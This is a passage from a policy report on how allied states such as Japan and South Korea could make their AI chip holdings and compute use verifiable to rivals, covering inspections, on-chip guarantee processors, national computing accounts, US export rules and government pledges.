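They choose 1,200 chips across all the sites and find every one. This workload is manageable, since the IAEA checked about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020. Baker very roughly estimates that a worldwide system would check 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year, even if the world had 2.5 billion of them.

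**Extra chips.** The sample cannot reveal chips the state left off the list, so inspectors walk through the server rooms, count the racks, compare the rooms with the drawings and install cameras. They also read the electricity meters. At 1.4 kW a chip, the national centre should draw about 35 MW at full load. If inspectors can predict this only to within 5%, the uncertainty is 1.75 MW, the draw of 1,250 chips. The meters would reveal a secret hall full of chips but not a few extra racks.

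**Use.** Over 90 days the national centre has 2.25 million chip-days available. A forbidden run of 10^25 operations would take about 289,000. Billing records, power readings and staff interviews account for 90% of the time, leaving 225,000 chip-days unexplained, so the centre could not have completed a forbidden run in that quarter. But if the same share is unexplained next quarter, the total reaches 450,000 chip-days, which is more than enough for one. Slow diversion of plutonium creates the same problem. To rule out a forbidden run over a whole year, inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the centre's chip time.

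At the end of the first quarter, the inspectors could fairly report that the declared chips were at their declared sites, that they had found no sign of extra chips there, and that the records left too little unexplained time at the national centre for a forbidden run. They would have to add that they had not rerun any of the work, so the last finding depended on the operator having described each job honestly. They could say nothing about computing power that the state rented abroad.

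They would also have to explain the 150 missing chips. On their own, these chips would need more than five years for a run of 10^25 operations, so they hardly matter today. After two more years of progress at the same rate, they could get the same result in about 54 days. Inspectors could therefore safely leave the discrepancy unresolved in the first report, but it might become the most important item in a later one.

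### Chips that enforce a promise

Because inspections cannot settle what a later government will do, some engineers hope to build promises about the future into the chips themselves.

Aarne and Petrie propose putting a second processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone opens it. This "guarantee processor" would monitor the chip's work and issue signed statements about it, for example that a training run had stayed below a limit, without revealing the model or the data. It could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. If changing the rules required the approval of several governments, no single government could lift the restrictions on its chips by breaking the agreement.

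They discuss two kinds of guarantee that could reduce a rival's reason to strike first. A balance-of-power guarantee would stop any state from getting too far ahead. The chips might cap training compute or require a regularly renewed licence that each bloc of countries could withhold. A sovereignty guarantee would let a state keep developing AI while proving that it was not building anything that threatened other states' security, such as a way to defeat their nuclear deterrents.

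Aarne and Petrie call both ideas radical and speculative. A cap is easier to check because the processor only has to count operations, but the leading state would give up much of its advantage. It would give up less under a sovereignty guarantee, but the guarantee is far harder to verify. Nobody can list in advance every technology that might undermine a deterrent, and inspectors might have to monitor a country's whole research system. The licence also creates a political problem, because if China could withhold it, China could switch off Japanese companies' computers during an unrelated dispute.

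The hardware is also years away. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those most useful for treaties were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, and think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Japan's national computing centre is due to open in June 2028, so its first chips will probably arrive without any such device.

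Even finished hardware would need inspectors. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one device in every 1,000 to check for sabotage during manufacture. If 1,000 devices had been compromised, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one, but it would almost certainly miss a single compromised device, which might be enough to steal a model. Ansari's more modest standard seems right. The enclosure should reveal tampering, as an IAEA seal does, even if it cannot always prevent it. A government could also avoid these devices entirely by using ordinary chips at a secret site, so inspectors would still need to search for hidden capacity.

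### Would a rival trust an ally's inspectors?

Japan or South Korea would find American inspectors the easiest to accept, because the US government is friendly and American companies already supply most of the chips. But inspection is meant to reassure a rival, and China might regard an American report on a Japanese data centre as worthless.

The proposals do not settle this. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out the question of how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. In the hypothetical inspection described at the beginning, a cheating state passed half the time and an honest one 98% of the time. Suppose the inspectors are the state's allies, and are just as skilled but would tell the rival about only one in five of the violations they found. A cheating state would then pass 90% of the time. A clean report would multiply the rival's odds that the state is cheating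 by 0.92 instead of 0.51, so the report would be barely more informative than a pledge.

The rival's view of the inspectors would depend on what it feared. If China worried that Japan might act alone, American inspectors could be fairly credible, since the United States has its own reasons to dislike surprises from an ally. But if it saw Japan's chips as a reserve for the United States, it would see American inspectors as part of the threat. South Korean inspectors might be slightly more credible because South Korea and Japan trust each other less, though both are still American allies.

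The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow avoided the difficulty by letting each side inspect the other. MIRI's draft treaty follows that example and supports separate checking by the United States and China. A US ally would then have to admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres, close to the secrets its companies most want to keep from China, and would probably refuse unless China accepted similar visits.

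A compromise would be for allies to do the inspecting and give the rival evidence it could test for itself. China could choose the serial numbers at random, for example, and watch by video as American inspectors found the chips. It could also receive the fingerprints that Cankaya and colleagues propose without seeing the data behind them. Aarne and Petrie suggest something similar for hardware, in which two blocs each build one of a pair of processors that must agree before the chip will work. Countries outside both blocs could then trust the chip if they believed the two blocs would not conspire.

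These arrangements would work best for declared chips. They would not help China find a secret cluster, and a Chinese official who suspected one would have little reason to believe American inspectors who said they had found nothing.

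## Published computing accounts, supplier conditions and national pledges

An allied government can try to reassure others before an inspectorate exists. It could publish a yearly account of its AI chips, let the United States attach conditions to them, or promise not to use them in certain ways.

### A model computing account

Japan's plutonium account lists the stock at the start of the year, what arrived and left, and the stock at the end. A chip account could use the same format. The one below continues the made-up example of an ally with 40,000 chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100.

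| Line | Chips | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Held at home at the start of the year | 40,000 | Yes, against the previous account |
| Received | +12,000 | Mostly, if suppliers published their deliveries |
| Sold or moved abroad | −500 | Only if the receiving countries published accounts too |
| Retired | −900 | Partly, from typical failure rates and proof of destruction |
| **Held at home at the end of the year** | **50,600** | Large sites only, from satellite images and power use |
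| Owned or rented abroad | 9,000 | Only if the host countries published accounts too |

The country held an average of 45,300 chips at home over the year, which gives about 16.5 million chip-days of computing time. In a second part of the account, it would report how it used that time.

| Use | Million chip-days | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.0 | Hardly |
| Inference (running finished models) | 7.4 | Hardly |
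| Research experiments | 2.5 | Hardly |
| Idle or under repair | 1.6 | Roughly, from power use |

Chip deliveries are the easiest part of a national computing account to check, because the supplier also has a record of them. American exporters already tell their government how many chips they ship and to whom. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that these filings are secret and that they record total shipments, not what a site holds today. The US government could still publish a yearly total of chips shipped to each country, much as Britain and France publish how much foreign plutonium they hold. The total would be imperfect, because many chips pass through small resellers before they reach their final owner.

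The "retired" line needs more scrutiny, since a chip reported as scrap could be running in a secret data centre. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, the invented country would lose about 200 chips a year to breakdowns, but it reports 900 retired. Chip owners may have replaced the other 700 with faster ones, but the government would have to show where the old chips went. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction.

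Outsiders could check almost nothing about how the chips were used. On the assumptions behind the earlier breakout estimates, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A government could hide such a run by labelling it as inference, and it would make up about 39% of the 7.4 million chip-days declared under that label. Honest companies would also disagree about the labels, because developers now improve new models partly by having them generate large numbers of practice answers, which is inference done for training.

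The account would also have to list chips by type. If the 12,000 new chips were four times as fast as an H100, the country would have 27% more chips but more than twice as much computing power.

Even a perfect yearly account would arrive too late to warn anyone of a large computing run. A country with 27,500 of the newest chips might finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, long before the account reported it. The accounts would slowly become more valuable, as each new one had to agree with the earlier ones and with the records of suppliers and neighbours.

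### What governments and companies publish now

The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan began in 2023, produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. NEC and SoftBank, both investors in Japan's national AI project, were among the first to answer. The questionnaire covers topics such as how a company looks for risks, protects its models and handles incidents, but not how many chips it has.

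American state laws are stricter but address similar issues. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes California's law, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

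Better figures exist but are not published. Some foreign data centres have validated end-user status, a US approval that lets them receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In return they must keep inventory logs and report to the US government every six months.

Public sources show what a government plans to buy, how a company says it manages risk, and Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the world's chips. They do not provide an official national total that includes private companies' chips and those rented abroad. That total would be the most useful thing for an ally to publish first, because suppliers' records could contradict a false figure.

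### Could a chip lack a purpose?

Japan promises to hold no plutonium without a specified purpose, but plutonium rarely counts as surplus under this promise because owners can keep postponing its planned use. A similar rule for chips would be even weaker, because "renting to customers" is a real purpose that covers every chip in a commercial data centre, and the customers can change by the hour.

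Counting idle chips would not help much. Plutonium can be stored for decades, but an AI chip loses value quickly, so a hedging government would have no reason to leave its chips in a warehouse. It would let companies and hospitals use them, while planning to take control of the chips in a crisis.

A stated purpose is more reassuring when it limits how engineers connect the chips. Training a very large model requires 10,000 chips working on one job, but a service that answers patients' questions does not. A government could declare the largest group of chips it would link at each site, and inspectors or staff could later report any larger group.

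That would still do little about the national projects in Japan and South Korea, whose stated purpose is to train large models. Their statements of purpose would have to include the size of each planned training run and a date by which the chips would go to other users. If the government could change the date every year, the rule would fail in the same way as the plutonium promise.

### What Washington controls in late 2026

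The United States keeps its consent rights over nuclear fuel for as long as the fuel exists, whoever holds it. A new American chip rule also applies abroad, but it depends on whom a data centre serves. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo.

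The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points on a scale of chip performance. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The control also covers later changes, so a Japanese data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer years after buying its chips needs American permission, even if it bought them second-hand.

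The same data centre needs no permission under this rule to train a model of any size for the Japanese government. The bureau also removed the export category that the Biden administration had created for trained models in a rule that nobody enforced. The US government therefore has much less say over a model that a Japanese company trains on American chips than over the plutonium it makes from American uranium.

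| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on Japan and South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force | Applies above roughly 760 H100s |
| Licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | In force | None |
| Biden-era worldwide licensing | Formally rescinded | None |
| Government assurances and inspections for large purchases | Draft, withdrawn in March | Could have covered both national projects |
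| Location checks on exported chips (Chip Security Act) | Proposed | Would apply |

The withdrawn US draft rule on AI chip exports came closest to nuclear consent rights. According to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), it would have given Washington broad control over whether other countries could build AI facilities, and on what conditions. The research firm TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that foreign companies seeking up to 100,000 chips might have needed their own government to give assurances to the US government, and that installations of nearly 200,000 might have had to accept American inspectors. Buyers seeking an exemption would have had to run software that prevented their chips from being linked into large clusters. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft about a week after the first reports, according to Bloomberg Government's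 *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026), and an official called it preliminary.

A House committee passed the Chip Security Act unanimously in March, and in mid-November it was one of three chip bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden country. An industry group that includes Nvidia called the idea "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's own staff had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this."

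### Location checks and end-use audits

Officials could check a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places, visiting the data centre, or watching a live video tour in which staff follow unexpected instructions. Avellar and Grunewald also propose choosing serial numbers at random and giving each chip's owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to an American embassy or consulate. A missing or late chip would lead to an investigation.

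They rate these requests to return chips by mail as highly effective. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by researchers at Georgetown University, rates them less highly, placing them below timed signals and physical inspections. CSET thinks location checks would help enforcement at a reasonable cost, but says advocates have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings.

Visits can fail too. American prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test that the equipment runs. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring surprise, so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand.

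All these methods are designed to detect chips that have leaked to China, and they would be much worse at revealing chips that Japan was hiding from its neighbours. Staff could take a chip from a secret Japanese data centre to the embassy in Tokyo within 48 hours, and its timed replies would correctly place it in Japan.

An export licence would need terms about use to resemble consent rights over an ally's own AI. It might require notice before a large training run and let auditors compare the declared use with billing records. However, use is harder to check than location. Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, and a medium rating to auditing how cloud companies divide their computing power among customers.

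Washington would also need a way to respond to a breach. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* points out that the bill cannot require a "kill switch", so the chips would keep working. The main penalty would be to stop further deliveries. That might be severe over several years, but it would come too late to stop a month-long training run. Better algorithms would also weaken the penalty, because the ally could get more each year from the chips it already had.

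### Why American control may not calm Beijing

Conditions of this kind would let Washington see whether an ally was passing chips to China and, if they included terms about use, whether the ally was planning a surprise of its own. A Chinese official has little reason to care about the smuggling, because the chips would be going to China.

Strict American control over Japan's chips could matter to Beijing, but only if Beijing feared that Japan would act without the United States. Suppose Chinese officials see a 10% chance that Japan will one day act alone in using its AI against China, and a 20% chance that it will do so together with the United States. Strict control might cut the first figure to 4%. But if that control also convinced them that Japan's chips were available to Washington, and so raised the second figure to 26%, the total would still be 30%. A larger rise would leave them more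 worried than before.

Chinese commentary points to the second fear. Researchers at Fudan University wrote that a country's ability to train its own leading models might come to depend on White House approval. In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains and other sensitive technology. *《旧金山宣言》挡不住AI开放合作的大势* (Zhang, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, described the declaration as turning the supply chain into a tool of strategic competition. China's Foreign Ministry objected to closed "small circles". China is a rival whose companies are hurt by the controls, so these public complaints are weak evidence of what its planners fear. But nothing in them suggests that American supervision of allies makes Beijing feel safer.

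American control could reassure China if it visibly reduced Japan's capability. China dropped its complaint about Japan's research plutonium after Washington got Japan to ship the material out. A public American limit on how many chips Japan could receive might have a similar effect, but a confidential audit clause in an export licence probably would not.

### What states have promised

Most recent national promises about AI concern which partners a country will work with and how lightly it will regulate. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries signed an American-backed declaration that favours growth over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Pax Silica is the American initiative to secure the supply of chips and other AI inputs, and the EU joined it the same week. *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick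 sides* (2026) reports that the State Department then drafted a letter warning the signatories against also joining China's rival organisation, which had 38 members by August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

A few promises involve restraint. Japan and South Korea endorsed a 2023 American declaration on responsible military use of AI, which is not legally binding. Its measures include legal reviews and testing. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment limits the size of AI models or requires governments to tell others about them.

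The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a duty of notice, but the duty falls on companies. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model it plans to offer in Europe will take more than 10^25 operations to train. The Commission is the EU's own regulator and has no duty to tell Beijing.

An ally could turn the idea into a promise to other governments. The table compares it with two other possible pledges.

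| Pledge | Who could revoke it | Cost of revoking it | How a breach might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training above a stated limit without notice | The cabinet, or parliament if it were law | Low, unless chip deliveries depended on it | Power use, staff, or a model too strong for the declared training |
| Outside testing before release | The same | Lost trust among customers and foreign regulators | A release with no test report |
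| No secret military project | The cabinet, possibly in secret | Almost none while the secret held | A leak or an unexplained budget |

A breach of the testing pledge would be the easiest to see, but the pledge would not cover the models a rival fears most, those a government builds for its own use. The government would never release such models, so it would never have to test them.

By contrast, a promise not to run a secret military project addresses the fear directly, but honest and dishonest governments would both make it, and outsiders would have almost no way to tell them apart. For decades, Japan allowed nuclear weapons into its ports despite promising to keep them out, and did not admit it.

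The notice pledge is the most useful of the three if the notice comes early. Suppose Japan's planned 27,500 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 26 days. If the government had two weeks after training started to report it, other governments might have only 12 days before the model was finished. Notice a month before the start would give them about eight weeks. The pledge should also require several months' warning before a government withdraws, as the NPT does. Otherwise, a cabinet could cancel the pledge the day training began.

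A government could make any of these pledges harder to break by putting it into law, or by agreeing that its suppliers would stop deliveries after a breach. The second method would add a real penalty, though only Washington could impose it.

### What openness would cost the ally

Published figures can reveal company secrets. If a country has only one large AI project, the national figure for training compute is close to that project's computing budget, and a competitor could use it to judge how far behind the project is. The government could report training and research as a single figure or delay publication by a year. Either change would protect the company but make the account less useful to a worried neighbour.

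A saboteur could also use the information. Publishing the addresses of the largest data centres would give away little, because attackers can already find them through satellite images and news reports. Revealing which site was training the national model, and when, would be far more dangerous. An ally could sensibly publish national totals and give addresses and schedules only to inspectors.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that building location checks into chips would create new weaknesses in systems that American allies depend on. The bill's ban on kill switches eases the fear that Washington could turn off a Japanese hospital's computers, but it does not stop a hacker from finding a fault in the location software.

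The largest drawback is probably dependence. Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to build latent AI capability in case it loses access to American AI. If Washington can halt chip deliveries whenever it dislikes how an ally uses the chips, that capability may fail in the emergency it was built for. Allies are already committing themselves further to American suppliers. Stan (2026) reports in *Japan says progress made on $550B pact* that the EU's trade deal commits it to buying American chips, and that AI and chips will be a major part of the next round of Japan's investments in the United States.

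*The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, recommending that governments limit direct chip sales to small buyers and steer them towards renting time in large data centres, which are easier to track. If those data centres were American, an ally that rented from them would have very few chips on its territory for outsiders to count and very little capability of its own.

Japan's nuclear agreement may offer a better model. Japan accepted lasting American rights over its fuel, but it got 30 years' advance consent to reprocessing, which Washington could suspend only in extreme circumstances. An ally might likewise offer a yearly account and early notice of large training runs in exchange for guaranteed chip deliveries that could be stopped only on narrow grounds. Congress's auditors objected in 1988 that nobody could foresee the risks of reprocessing 30 years ahead. AI changes much faster, so the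 two governments would be wise to agree terms for only two or three years at a time.
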